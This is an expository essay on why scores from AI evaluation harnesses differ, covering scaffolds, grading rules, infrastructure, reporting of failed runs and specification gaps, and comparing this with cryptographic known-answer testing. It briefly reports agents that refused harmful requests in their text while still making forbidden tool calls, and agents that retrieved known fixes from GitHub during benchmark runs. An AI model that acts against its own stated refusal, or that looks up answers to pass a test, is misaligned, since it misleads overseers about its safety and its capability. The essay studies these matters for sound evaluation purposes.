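In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). They also repeated runs with nothing changed, as a baseline for judging the differences between scaffolds. No scaffold led consistently across models. Where the data could bound the difference between two scaffolds, the bound was 2 to 5 points.

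*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) gives more detail on five of the models. Two of them attempted 447 tasks, and each scored within two points of its Claude Code result when run with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, and rerunning the same scaffold also flipped 13%.

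OpenCode was an exception, trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading by 14 with another. Dickson reports that about half of one OpenCode deficit was associated with runs that hit a 32,000-token limit on the model's output, often before the model had written a patch. Claude Code hit the same limit with the same model but automatically prompted it to continue. A token limit had also lowered Singapore's first GSM8K score in the 2024 pilot.

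Smaller studies give similar numbers. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points within a model. Only the 8-point difference, equal to four tasks, was statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks*, the biology software company LatchBio reports that the Pi scaffold beat Claude Code by 4.6 points on a benchmark of short tasks and lost by 4.8 on one of long tasks. Simply rerunning an evaluation on SWE-bench Verified can produce a gap of that size, although LatchBio calls these swings large.

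All of this assumes that the scaffold is properly connected to the benchmark. Dickson mentions an earlier study, cited by Liu and Han, in which the same scaffold and model scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point gap is several times larger than any difference between scaffolds in Liu and Han's own results.

### The same runs under different reporting rules

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) avoided rerun noise by taking public records of what models had already produced and changing only the reporting rule. The model, the scaffold and the random variation in the run were therefore the same on both sides of each comparison.

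| Benchmark | Recorded output | Rules compared | Effect on scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | short programs | variants of the grading code | 0.6 |
| GPQA | multiple-choice answers | variants of answer extraction | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | code patches | missing patches counted as failures or left out | 2.3, in the gap between two agents |
| BrowseComp | answers to research questions | fixed rules or a judge model | 4.2 |
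| τ-bench | customer-service tool calls | final state of the database or the calls themselves | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench | entries to machine-learning competitions | above the median or gold medal only | 20.9 |

The most troubling result is from τ-bench, where the choice of grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though both kinds of grading rule sound reasonable. An agent in this benchmark helps a simulated customer by calling tools that read and change a database. One grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state, while others compare the agent's calls with an expected sequence or set. An agent that reaches the right state through unexpected calls can pass the state check but fail a comparison of its calls.

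The gap on MLE-Bench is larger but less surprising. The same competition entries score 34.2% if beating the median counts as a pass and 13.3% if only a gold medal does. Beating the median and winning gold are different achievements, so either score would mislead readers only if someone published it as a "pass rate" without defining a pass.

The SWE-bench case shows how a seemingly minor rule works. Both agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, used the same version of GPT-4o on the same 500 tasks. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 tasks and Agentless submitted none for 4. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of tasks they solved. If a missing patch counts as a failure, the gap is 15.6 points:

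$$\frac{b}{500} - \frac{a}{500} = 0.156, \quad \text{so} \quad b = a + 78.$$

If missing patches are left out, the denominators change and the gap falls to 13.3 points:

$$\frac{a + 78}{496} - \frac{a}{450} = 0.133.$$

Solving this gives $a \approx 118$, and the rounding in the two published gaps allows anything from 116 to 120. With 116 and 194 solved tasks, the scores are:

| Missing patches | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
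|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Left out | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 points |

Excluding tasks with no patch multiplies SWE-agent's score by 500/450, or 1.11, and Agentless's by only 500/496, or 1.01. The rule therefore favours whichever agent more often fails to produce a patch. It doesn't change which agent scores higher here, because SWE-agent, with 116 solved tasks, would have needed 204 missing patches to come out ahead.

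Neither rule is right in every case. A missing patch is a failure if the agent gave up, but it is no evidence about the agent if the server crashed. Readers need to know how many runs of each kind there were, but Masters and colleagues found that none of 50 popular code repositories reports failed runs next to the headline score.

Masters and colleagues conclude that reporting rules matter more as evaluations become more complex. The table fits that conclusion, since scores for short programs and multiple-choice answers barely changed. However, it covers only six benchmarks, which they chose because the public records allowed rescoring. The largest gap also comes from two openly different definitions of success. The results are therefore good evidence that the effect can be large, but weak evidence about its usual size.

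The part of the record that a grader reads can matter even more for safety. Masters and colleagues also reanalysed GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents with tools refuse harmful requests. The agent's written response was safe in 4,855 cases, but in 1,002 of those (20.6%) the agent also made forbidden tool calls. In 997 of the 1,002, it refused the request in its text. A harness that grades only the text would count all 4,855 cases as safe.

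Sometimes the grader never runs. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards, HAL and tau2-bench, using only their published files. On an airline customer-service benchmark, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than a scaffold built for the benchmark on tasks that involve the database. The general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so only about half of its runs were graded, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those remaining runs under the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed.

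Liu also regraded saved runs with a newer version of a grader. A faulty check misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. A drop that large would probably prompt someone to investigate. The 13-point gap is more dangerous because it had a believable explanation, which was that an agent gives up some accuracy by being general-purpose.

Cost figures have the same weakness. Liu found that one leaderboard column counted nested model calls twice. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) corrects the costs in an earlier version of the study because of a defect in the study's usage records.

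### Memory, time limits and network access

A harness for multiple-choice questions should give the same score on a laptop and on a server, but the machine can affect an agent's score because the agent installs software, runs programs and waits for them to finish. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The setup with the most resources scored 6 points higher than the one with the least (p < 0.01), a larger gap than often separates the top models on a leaderboard.

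ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that Anthropic tried six resource configurations. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra room mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. The first effect removes measurement error, but the second makes the test easier, so evaluators cannot assume that more memory is better. Repeated runs can average out rerun noise but not this difference, because the resource limits are the same in every run.

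The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Sonnet 5 was an exception. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes reached the time limit or its output limit.

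Terminal-Bench's version numbers now also indicate how a change affects old scores. A change to the tasks or the agent's environment raises the first number, and the agents must run again. A change to only the grading raises the second number, and the stored outputs just need regrading. A change that raises the third number, such as new documentation, leaves old scores valid.

The environment also includes network access, which can change what a benchmark measures. Dickson reports that when Liu and Han checked their early runs with web access, the agent had retrieved the original human-written fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. Repeating the experiment with the network open would mostly measure the ability to find an answer online.

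### What happened when scBench moved to Inspect

scBench is a LatchBio benchmark in which an agent analyses gene-activity data from single cells and writes its answer to a file. It has 394 tasks, of which 30 are public. A developer ported those 30 to Inspect and rewrote the graders to match the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had passed 15 of the 30 tasks in the original setup, which used mini-SWE-agent, but in the port it passed only 30%.

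A 20-point drop sounds conclusive, but 30 tasks are very few. Each score has a standard error of about 9 points, so if the two runs were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 12.5, and chance could plausibly produce the drop. The differences that the developer found in the software are better evidence:

- The port's simple fallback scaffold started a new Python process for every Python call, so data that the agent had loaded in one call was gone in the next. In the original, agents usually put a whole script into one call.
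- Both setups had a limit of 100. The original counted steps, each made up of a reply and its result, while Inspect counted every message, which roughly halved the number of turns.
- Inspect cut tool output at 16 kilobytes by default, whereas the original kept about a megabyte.
- The port's first prompt told the model that the work was bioinformatics and listed useful software libraries. The original prompt did neither, so this difference favoured the port.

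The developer also tried accepting an answer from the conversation when the agent had failed to write the file. That raised pass rates by about ten percent, but the developer dropped the change because the original scored such runs as zero. The port had copied the questions and the grading, but not the conditions in which the agent worked. Once it ran the real mini-SWE-agent inside Inspect, the scores moved towards the original ones, so Inspect was probably not the main cause of the difference.

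### The third joint exercise

The scBench port changed several things at once, whereas the third joint exercise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science changed them one at a time (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). One strand tested agents for fraud and data leaks and compared judge models with human annotators. The other, led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested cybersecurity skills.

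The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models (Model E and Model F in the report) on the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. The baseline runs used a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running shell commands and Python.

Most of the changes had little effect. The analysts fitted a statistical model to all the results and found no significant effect from the prompt or from removing either kind of tool. In the raw averages for Intercode, two prompts with extra guidance on reasoning lowered Model E's success rate from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and Model F's from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. On Cybench, no prompt changed either model's average by more than 1.5 points.

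Removing a tool was a mild intervention because the shell and Python stayed installed on the machine. Agents that lost the Python tool could start Python from the shell, and agents that lost the shell tools could run shell commands from Python. Success fell somewhat, most clearly when Model E lost its shell tools. The workarounds also took many more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode.

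As temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% of its value, while Model F was much less sensitive. Seah and colleagues suggest this is because Model F's other sampling settings restricted its choice of words. Two evaluators who both publish "temperature 1.15" could therefore get different scores if they don't also publish the other sampling settings.

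Doubling the token limit to 5 million barely changed Model E's success rate on Cybench, even though the model had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. The analysts also calculated scores under lower limits by counting a success only if the agent had used fewer tokens than the limit. Both models gained little beyond one million tokens. In the transcripts, Model E often repeated a plan that had already failed.

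These results should be weighed against the large gaps, but they have limits. On Cybench the models succeeded about 10% of the time or less, which leaves little room for a setting to lower the score. All the teams also worked in Inspect from a shared baseline, so the exercise measured the effect of known settings within one harness. Independent harnesses can also differ in ways that nobody has listed.

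Faults in the environment may have mattered more than several of the settings. The analysts searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. These figures are rough because an agent can meet an error message but fail for another reason. Seah and colleagues also think that more capable models would probably have solved the affected tasks anyway. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, and four of ten attempts failed as a direct result. Institutes using the same instructions could not have found this mistake by comparing their scores.

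## Which differences are errors and which are choices?

The gaps so far came from a faulty token limit, different scaffolds, graders that never ran and ordinary rerun noise, among other things. A conformance test can only fail a harness for breaking a rule, and for many of these gaps nobody had written one. Five classes of cause cover nearly all of them:

- A coding error is a departure from the procedure that a harness should follow. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) reports one from a new harness for research agents, in which a mismatch between two parts of the code recorded every failed script as a success.
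- An unstated choice arises when a benchmark's description leaves a step open and harnesses fill it differently. The MMLU prompts that differed by a space and the word "Choices" are an example.
- A deliberate difference arises when evaluators knowingly use different procedures. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, used one method of picking output tokens for every model. It put Dream-7B at 44.5% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where the model's developers had published 57.9%.
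- A serving difference arises when the same model runs on different software, hardware or settings. According to *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026), the libraries that run models can apply chat formats, split text into tokens and set sampling options differently, with effects that depend strongly on the model.
- Chance variation is the difference between repeated runs of an identical procedure.

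Three questions separate most cases:

| Cause | Is there a written procedure for the step? | Does a harness depart from it? | Does the gap survive reruns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Yes | Yes, by mistake | Usually |
| Unstated choice | No | There is nothing to depart from | Yes |
| Deliberate difference | Often one per evaluator | Only from the other evaluator's | Yes |
| Serving difference | Rarely one that covers serving | No | Yes, until both harnesses use the same host |
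| Chance variation | Yes or no | No | No |

When two harnesses' scores differ, it saves time to first find out where the difference arises, by giving both harnesses the same stored outputs. If the scores still differ, the harnesses grade differently. If the scores agree, the cause lies in how the outputs were generated. A deliberate difference can look exactly like a coding error to an outsider, who may have to ask the evaluators whether they intended it.

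Some differences are hard to classify as errors or choices. Zhao and colleagues cite a report that Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA when lm-evaluation-harness ran it through one inference library and 0.070 through another. A user would call this a serving difference, but a maintainer could just as well call it a coding error, because the code that connects the harness to each library is part of the harness. Only a written statement of what the harness should send to each library would settle which it is.

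### How much has anyone written down?

Conformance tests are well suited to coding errors, because the specification defines the right output and maintainers can fix a harness that produces a different one. When the specification leaves a choice open, there is no right output until someone makes that choice. Doing so means deciding what the benchmark should measure, so the choice belongs to the benchmark's creators more than to a tester.

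*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined how often eight cybersecurity benchmarks specify their evaluation procedures. It checked nine parts of each procedure, including the prompt template, the token limit, the extraction rule and the treatment of invalid answers. Of the 72 entries, 28 had documentation that matched the released code, and 36 had no documented value. In the other 8, the released materials conflicted or made the documented procedure impossible to carry out. MMLU's computer-security questions had one gap in nine, while RedSage-Bench and SecBench had eight each.

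Three of the eight conflicts are clear departures from a written procedure. Another three are disagreements between two example scripts that the RedSage-Bench team released. One is a constant that appears in a configuration file but not in the paper, and one is a temperature for which nobody released code. On a strict reading, code departs from a written rule in 3 of the 72 entries, while 36 entries have no written rule. That is a large imbalance, although the entries cover only eight benchmarks from one field.

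Counting entries doesn't measure the size of their effects. CyberMetric's creators specified random sampling at temperature 1.0, but their code sets no temperature and in effect always takes the most likely token. Switching between the two changed one model's score by 40 points. When the documentation and the code conflict, either could be wrong. CTI-Bench's documentation calls for an exact match when a model names the group behind an attack, but the code also credits related groups, which raises one model's score from 32% to 62%. The code may be closer to what the creators wanted.

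### What 50 repositories do with failed runs

Masters and colleagues looked for unwritten rules in the code of 50 popular repositories. They pinned one version of each in April 2026 and read how it handles runs that crash, time out or return something unreadable. None of the 50 shows the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. In 11, failures silently change the headline score, 31 drop failures without a visible count, and 9 record them somewhere less prominent. These add up to 51 because one repository treats two groups of benchmarks differently. Fifteen of the repositories are frameworks for training models by reinforcement learning, so the sample is not limited to evaluation harnesses.

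When FastChat, the code behind the MT-Bench ranking, cannot find a score in a judge model's reply, it records −1 and then removes every −1 before averaging, so the average doesn't show these failures. If the judge's replies about one model are harder to parse than those about another, the two averages cover different questions. Inspect handles errors better because it reports them by default, but a user who turns this off gets no count of errors by type.

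The audit also produced a catalogue of 37 discrepancies: 22 in task success, 9 in costs or token counts and 6 in timing. It is weaker evidence than its size suggests. By Masters and colleagues' own grading, the entries break down as follows:

| What the entry compares | Entries |
|---|---|
| Two treatments of the same output, call, submission or run | 5 |
| The same model and workload in separate runs or reports | 13 |
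| Different conventions under one metric name | 12 |
| Settings within a single harness | 7 |

Four of the five same-output entries concern costs or tokens. The fifth is the SWE-bench gap between SWE-agent and Agentless, most of which comes from the agents' different patches rather than the reporting rule. So the catalogue has no measured case of two packages grading the same output differently for success. The regrading of stored runs is better evidence of such differences.

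Many entries are also choices. Meta let Llama-3.1-70B reason before answering on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and Meta's published score differs from the one on Hugging Face's leaderboard by about 18.5 points. In another entry, Meta used "MATH" to mean a full test set, while a leaderboard used it to mean 500 problems from that set.

### Three awkward events

An appendix to the audit is more useful here than the catalogue because it traces individual events through several packages. Masters and colleagues worked out the results by reading the code, without running it.

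The first event is a timeout on SWE-bench, where the grader runs each patch's tests in an isolated Docker container. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 50, and one of the others times out during testing. SWE-bench's grader counts the timeout as a failure and reports 50/100. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent can drop the task from the file they submit, which gives 50/99, or 50.5%. The verifiers package attempts one step up to five times, so it might recover the task and report 51/100.

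The exact fractions are plausible but not established. The retry in verifiers covers fetching the test specification, so it may not help once the tests are running. mini-SWE-agent loses results when a user interrupts the program, which is a coding error by any standard. Where a benchmark's rules don't cover timeouts, whether to count one against the agent is an unstated choice.

The second event is a hedged answer on GPQA, such as "probably B, though C is possible". OpenAI's simple-evals searches the text for a final answer in a set format, finds none and gives zero. Hugging Face's lighteval also marks it wrong. lm-evaluation-harness probably marks the model right, because the version that Masters and colleagues examined uses log-probability scoring. The marks differ because the scoring methods differ, so none of the three packages has necessarily made a mistake. The three marks also aren't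 strictly for the same output, since lm-evaluation-harness doesn't process the hedged text.

In the third case, a model answers a mathematics problem with $\frac{1}{2}$, written in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the answer key has 0.5. simple-evals uses a judge model to compare the two, and it may accept them as equal. lighteval converts answers to a standard form by fixed rules, which may not produce a match here. In verifiers, the comparison may raise an error, which the package scores as zero. The benchmark's rules should determine whether a fraction and a decimal count as the same answer. But a program that crashes on a valid answer and marks it wrong is faulty under any rules.

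### Why bug reports undercount scoring errors

Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions) from the GitHub pages of 57 harnesses and kept the 16,560 that concerned running an evaluation. They then used a language model to sort these issues by cause and by stage of the evaluation. On a sample, its cause labels agreed well with human labels (0.87 after correcting for chance).

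Missing features caused 24.3% of the issues, poor documentation 20.3% and missing checks on inputs or outputs 17.2%. Algorithmic errors, where the code runs but computes the wrong result, caused 8.3% overall, or about 1,370 issues. They were the most common cause at the assessment stage, where the harness marks outputs and calculates scores, and accounted for 25.9% of the issues there.

The 8.3% figure can't be read as the share of scores that are wrong, because users notice a crash but can mistake a wrong, plausible number for a valid result. One metric in Hugging Face's Evaluate library was named after a standard measure of overlap between image regions but calculated recall, which ignores false positives. It returned believable scores until a user compared them with another implementation. In lm-evaluation-harness, a user found a problem with scores near 1.0 on a set of summarisation tasks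 by checking them against published papers. Users need a second number to find such errors, and most published scores have none.

The harnesses offer little help in telling errors from choices. Only 13 of the 57 can attach a measure of uncertainty to a score, and 5 can alert users when a score drops between runs. Issue counts also give a typo in the documentation the same weight as a bug in lm-evaluation-harness that misclassified over 8,000 answers. The code assumed that the "unknown" answers on BBQ were always in fixed positions, but they weren't in the dataset the user had loaded.

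There are therefore very likely more scoring errors than reports, though the data aren't enough to tell how many more. Developers can also suspect a harness that works. The developers in *Position* suspected theirs when scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result, but the cause was a component that the model under test kept choosing.

### The case for fixed conditions, and the case against

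If every model gets the same prompt, token budget and scaffold, a difference in scores has fewer possible explanations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give an example from SWE-bench Pro, a harder counterpart to SWE-bench Verified. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest of these scores, and it scored 55.4% in Claude Code. Someone comparing the Claude Code score with a rival's score from the standard scaffold would credit the model with a lead, much of which comes from the scaffold.

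Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that, among comparable models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. Their example supports this only weakly, because it compares the effect of changing one model's scaffold with the spread among six models near the top of a leaderboard, which is bound to be narrow. Liu and Han's tight bounds on the differences between scaffolds are also evidence against the claim. But there is still a case for fixed conditions without it, because a 9.5-point change is enough to spoil a comparison.

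Identical settings can affect models very differently. RedSage-Bench's code stops every reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so it scored 0.0%, against 85.9% when Berriche and colleagues let it finish. SecEval allows five tokens per answer, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests failed, and the model still scored 0.3% because the grader found matching letters in the error messages. With 16 tokens it scored 81.4%. With the fixed decoding scheme in *dQwen3.5*, the median difference from published scores was only about two points over 18 comparisons, but two differences were about 13 points.

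A deeper objection to standard prompts is that they may reveal much less of a model's dangerous capabilities than a determined user could. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs to measure the most that such a user could get out of it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* makes this case for elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, scaffolds or repeated attempts to draw out what a trained model can do. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Evaluators also choose a limit on how much computation agents may use. The institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising this limit changed both the agents' measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appeared to advance.

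Elicitation makes scores harder to compare, because they then also depend on the evaluator's skill and patience. The institute concedes that current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models. If one team spends a month on a model and another spends a day, the difference in their scores is little evidence of a difference between the models. Developers also have an incentive to try harder when a high score would be good publicity than when it would trigger safety restrictions.

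### Can evaluators fix the grading and free the rest?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science proposes a compromise in its 2026 guidance. Evaluators should always grade outputs by the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but should decide how far to standardise the prompts and settings that generate those outputs based on their purpose. This works for the SQuAD comparison in the 2024 pilot, which used the same measure with different prompts, so a reader can take the spread in scores as information about prompting.

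The line between generating and grading is harder to draw for log-probability scoring, which has no written output to grade. Choosing it determines both how the model answers and how the answer is graded. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with log-probability scoring and 45.7% on generated answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. An evaluator who treats the scoring method as part of generation, and picks the better one for each model, would put the two within a point of each other. An evaluator who treats it as part of grading would have to use one method for both models. Gemma-4 would then lead by about 27 points under log-probability scoring, and Qwen3.6 would lead by about 40 on generated answers.

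Using the same grader for every model can also be unfair. On one set of stored RedSage-Bench answers, a model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the answer key exactly and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with the key. Applying the strict rule to every model would satisfy the guidance but still rank Primus-Merged by its formatting. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks is meant to test formatting, so they had one judge model read every model's answers. That is probably the better rule here, though it introduces the judge's errors.

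Identical grading also requires an identical rule for unusable outputs, which the guidance does not spell out. In one part of CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the released code excludes unreadable answers, so the model scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. The guidance also lets evaluators refine a rubric after seeing early outputs. That is sensible for open-ended tasks, but scores are comparable only if evaluators then freeze the rubric and regrade every model with it.

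If teams are free to choose their own generation step, some may put more effort into tuning it than others. The guidance suggests tuning prompts on 70–80% of the items and reporting a score on a separate 20–30%, which guards against fitting the prompt to the test. This doesn't ensure that teams tune equally hard, and it makes the score less precise. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond is about 50 questions, and at 75% accuracy the standard error rises from 3 points on the full set to 6. For agents, Zhang and colleagues suggest running every model in several scaffolds and reporting how much of the variation comes from each. That is more informative but multiplies the number of runs.

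The guidance also mainly covers capability tests, and it excludes agents, attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. Those are a large part of safety evaluation, and the compromise fits some of them poorly. For example, if a test is meant to measure how often a model deceives users in ordinary use, tuning the prompt to bring out deception changes what the test measures.

So the compromise holds for written answers to capability questions, provided that "grading" includes answer extraction and the treatment of failed runs. A shared specification is most clearly worth writing for those two steps. For generation, a tester can still check that the harness sends what the evaluator asked for, without deciding which temperature is best. CyberMetric's code would fail that check if its paper were the specification.

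## How does known-answer testing work in cryptography, and what has it missed?

Half of the evaluation steps that Berriche and colleagues checked had no written rule to test a harness against. Cryptographers rarely have this problem. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used by web browsers, phones and banks, uses a secret key to turn a 128-bit block of data into a 128-bit block of ciphertext. The published standard allows exactly one output for each combination of block and key. A known-answer test therefore only needs to run the implementation on some inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

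NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* allows programmers to rearrange the calculation for speed or any other reason. Any program that gives the same outputs as the standard's own algorithm counts as an equivalent implementation. A tester can therefore check AES programs without reading their code, even if the programs have no code in common.

### One test vector and one wrong bit

The 2001 edition of the standard includes the following test vector, which Yang, in *Example Vector of AES Encryption*, reprints. Each pair of hexadecimal digits is one byte, or eight bits:

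| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Plaintext | 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff |
| Key | 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f |
| Ciphertext | 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a |

An implementation passes only if it returns all 32 digits of the ciphertext. The test needs no equivalence margin, because a correct implementation gives the same answer every time.

Near misses are also unlikely. A good cipher spreads every small change across the whole block, as two encryptions under an all-zero key show. The plaintexts differ only in their first bit:

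| Plaintext | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 00000000000000000000000000000000 | 66e94bd4ef8a2c3b884cfa59ca342b2e |
| 80000000000000000000000000000000 | 3ad78e726c1ec02b7ebfe92b23d9ec34 |

The ciphertexts differ in 67 of their 128 bits, about as many as two unrelated numbers would. Designers want the same from hash functions, which condense a message of any length into a short value called a hash. Ideally, according to *The Untapped Potential of Ascon Hash Functions*, changing one input bit gives each output bit a 50% chance of flipping. So a program that misreads a single bit returns an obviously wrong answer, whereas a faulty evaluation harness can return a plausible score.

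A failed test vector shows that a program has a mistake but not where, so NIST also publishes intermediate values. AES first expands the key into a series of round keys, one for each stage of the encryption. For one sample key, which ends in the byte 3c, the first new piece is a0fafe17. If a program misread that last byte as 3d, a one-bit error, it would get a0fa3217 instead. As a result, 17 of the 128 bits in that round key would be wrong, and 33 in the next. A developer who compares the values in order can find the mistake at the first step, rather than having to trace it back through ten rounds of encryption.

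### A test session, step by step

NIST set up its algorithm testing programme with the Canadian government in 1995. The programme covers the algorithms that NIST approves or recommends, and a cryptographic product's algorithms must pass before it can get the certificate that US federal buyers require. For many years, accredited laboratories generated the tests with a tool from NIST. NIST's servers now generate them using the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol, which *ACVP Protocol* (Fussell, 2024) describes as a series of structured messages between the server and the implementer's software.

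As NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* explains, a session goes like this:

1. The implementer declares what the implementation can do. For a hash function, this includes the message lengths it accepts.
2. The server generates test cases to match those capabilities and sends the inputs without the answers.
3. The implementer's own connecting code feeds the inputs to the implementation, collects the outputs and sends them back.
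4. The server checks the outputs and returns a verdict.

A test case for a hash function is little more than a message, its length in bits and an identifying number, and the response is the hash. The server draws the messages at random, so an implementer can't pass by storing the answers to a published list.

Anyone can test against a free demonstration server, so developers can run the tests as they write the code. Only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to an official validation. Fussell says a main purpose of the protocol is speed, because under the older methods a company with a security fix could wait a long time to get the repaired version validated.

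### What the server cannot see

This is black-box testing, in which NIST sees only the inputs and outputs, not the implementation. It suits companies that keep their code secret, and it works equally well for a software library and a chip. It also follows from how the standards define correctness. The standard for SHA-3, a family of hash functions that NIST standardised in 2015, permits any procedure that gives the correct output for every input, so *ACVP SHA3 and SHAKE JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) rules out testing the internal steps.

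The disadvantage is that the server can't identify parts of the code that its inputs don't reach. It also can't verify that the answers came from the product rather than another correct program, which is one reason to involve an independent laboratory.

Invalid inputs are also hard to test. If an implementer's software rejects a malformed message, the server can't determine whether the implementation or the connecting code rejected it. This matters because customers who buy the implementation don't get the connecting code. Partly for this reason, the programme has mostly tested whether implementations process valid inputs correctly. Digital signatures are an exception, because the algorithm itself has to recognise invalid signatures.

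### What each type of test should expose

The basic design dates from 1977, when NIST's predecessor wrote tests for an earlier cipher, the Data Encryption Standard. One set of fixed vectors exercised every entry in the cipher's substitution tables. A second set used pseudorandom data, partly to catch devices whose makers had built them just to pass the fixed set. Current tests for hash functions have grown out of these:

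| Test | What the implementation must do | Faults it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vectors | Process inputs that the tester chose in advance | Wrong table entries and constants |
| Functional test | Process random messages of various lengths | Mistakes in splitting a message into blocks or padding the last one |
| Monte Carlo test | Process a long chain in which each output helps form the next input | Rare errors, memory leaks and crashes |
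| Variable output test | Produce hashes of various lengths | Mistakes in functions with adjustable output |
| Large data test | Hash a message of several gigabytes | Counters too small for the message |

The Monte Carlo test is the most ingenious of these. For AES in its simplest mode, Celi (2019), in *ACVP Symmetric Block Cipher Algorithm JSON Specification*, starts with a key $K_0$ and a plaintext $P_0$. The implementation encrypts the plaintext, encrypts the result, and continues for 1,000 encryptions:

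$$C_j = E_{K_i}(P_j), \qquad P_{j+1} = C_j, \qquad j = 0, \dots, 999.$$

It reports the last ciphertext, $C_{999}$, and uses it to make a new key. With 128-bit keys the rule is

$$K_{i+1} = K_i \oplus C_{999},$$

where $\oplus$ means flipping each bit of the key wherever the ciphertext has a 1. The last ciphertext also becomes the next starting plaintext. After 100 rounds the implementation has done 100,000 encryptions, but the server has only 100 final ciphertexts to compare. Because AES spreads every change, an error anywhere in the chain will almost certainly corrupt everything after it.

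A long chain is good at finding errors that affect a small share of inputs. If a fault affects a random fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ encryptions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

A single random test has a 0.01% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in 10,000, while a chain of 100,000 tests has a 99.995% chance. If the fault affects one input in $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion), the chain's chance of finding it falls to 0.002%.

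The calculation also assumes that the fault depends on the message's contents rather than its length. The standard SHA-3 chain hashes messages of at most two different lengths, so it could run forever without triggering a fault that occurs only with longer messages.

### Building blocks and random numbers

Many cryptographic algorithms use others as components. HMAC-SHA-256, for example, uses the hash function SHA-256 to check that nobody has altered a message. NIST tests the components separately, so that testers can concentrate on the new steps in each higher-level algorithm. An implementation of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers, must have validated versions of four SHA-3 functions before its key generation can pass. This avoids repeated work, but any gap in the tests of a component also affects every algorithm built on it.

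Randomised algorithms have no single correct output. A key generator should return a new key each time, and some signature methods produce a different valid signature each time. Testers handle this in two ways. They can supply the random values as part of the input. Given a fixed seed, ML-KEM's key generation has exactly one correct result, so an ordinary known-answer test works. They can also check a property of the output. For example, the test server can use the public key to check that a signature is valid.

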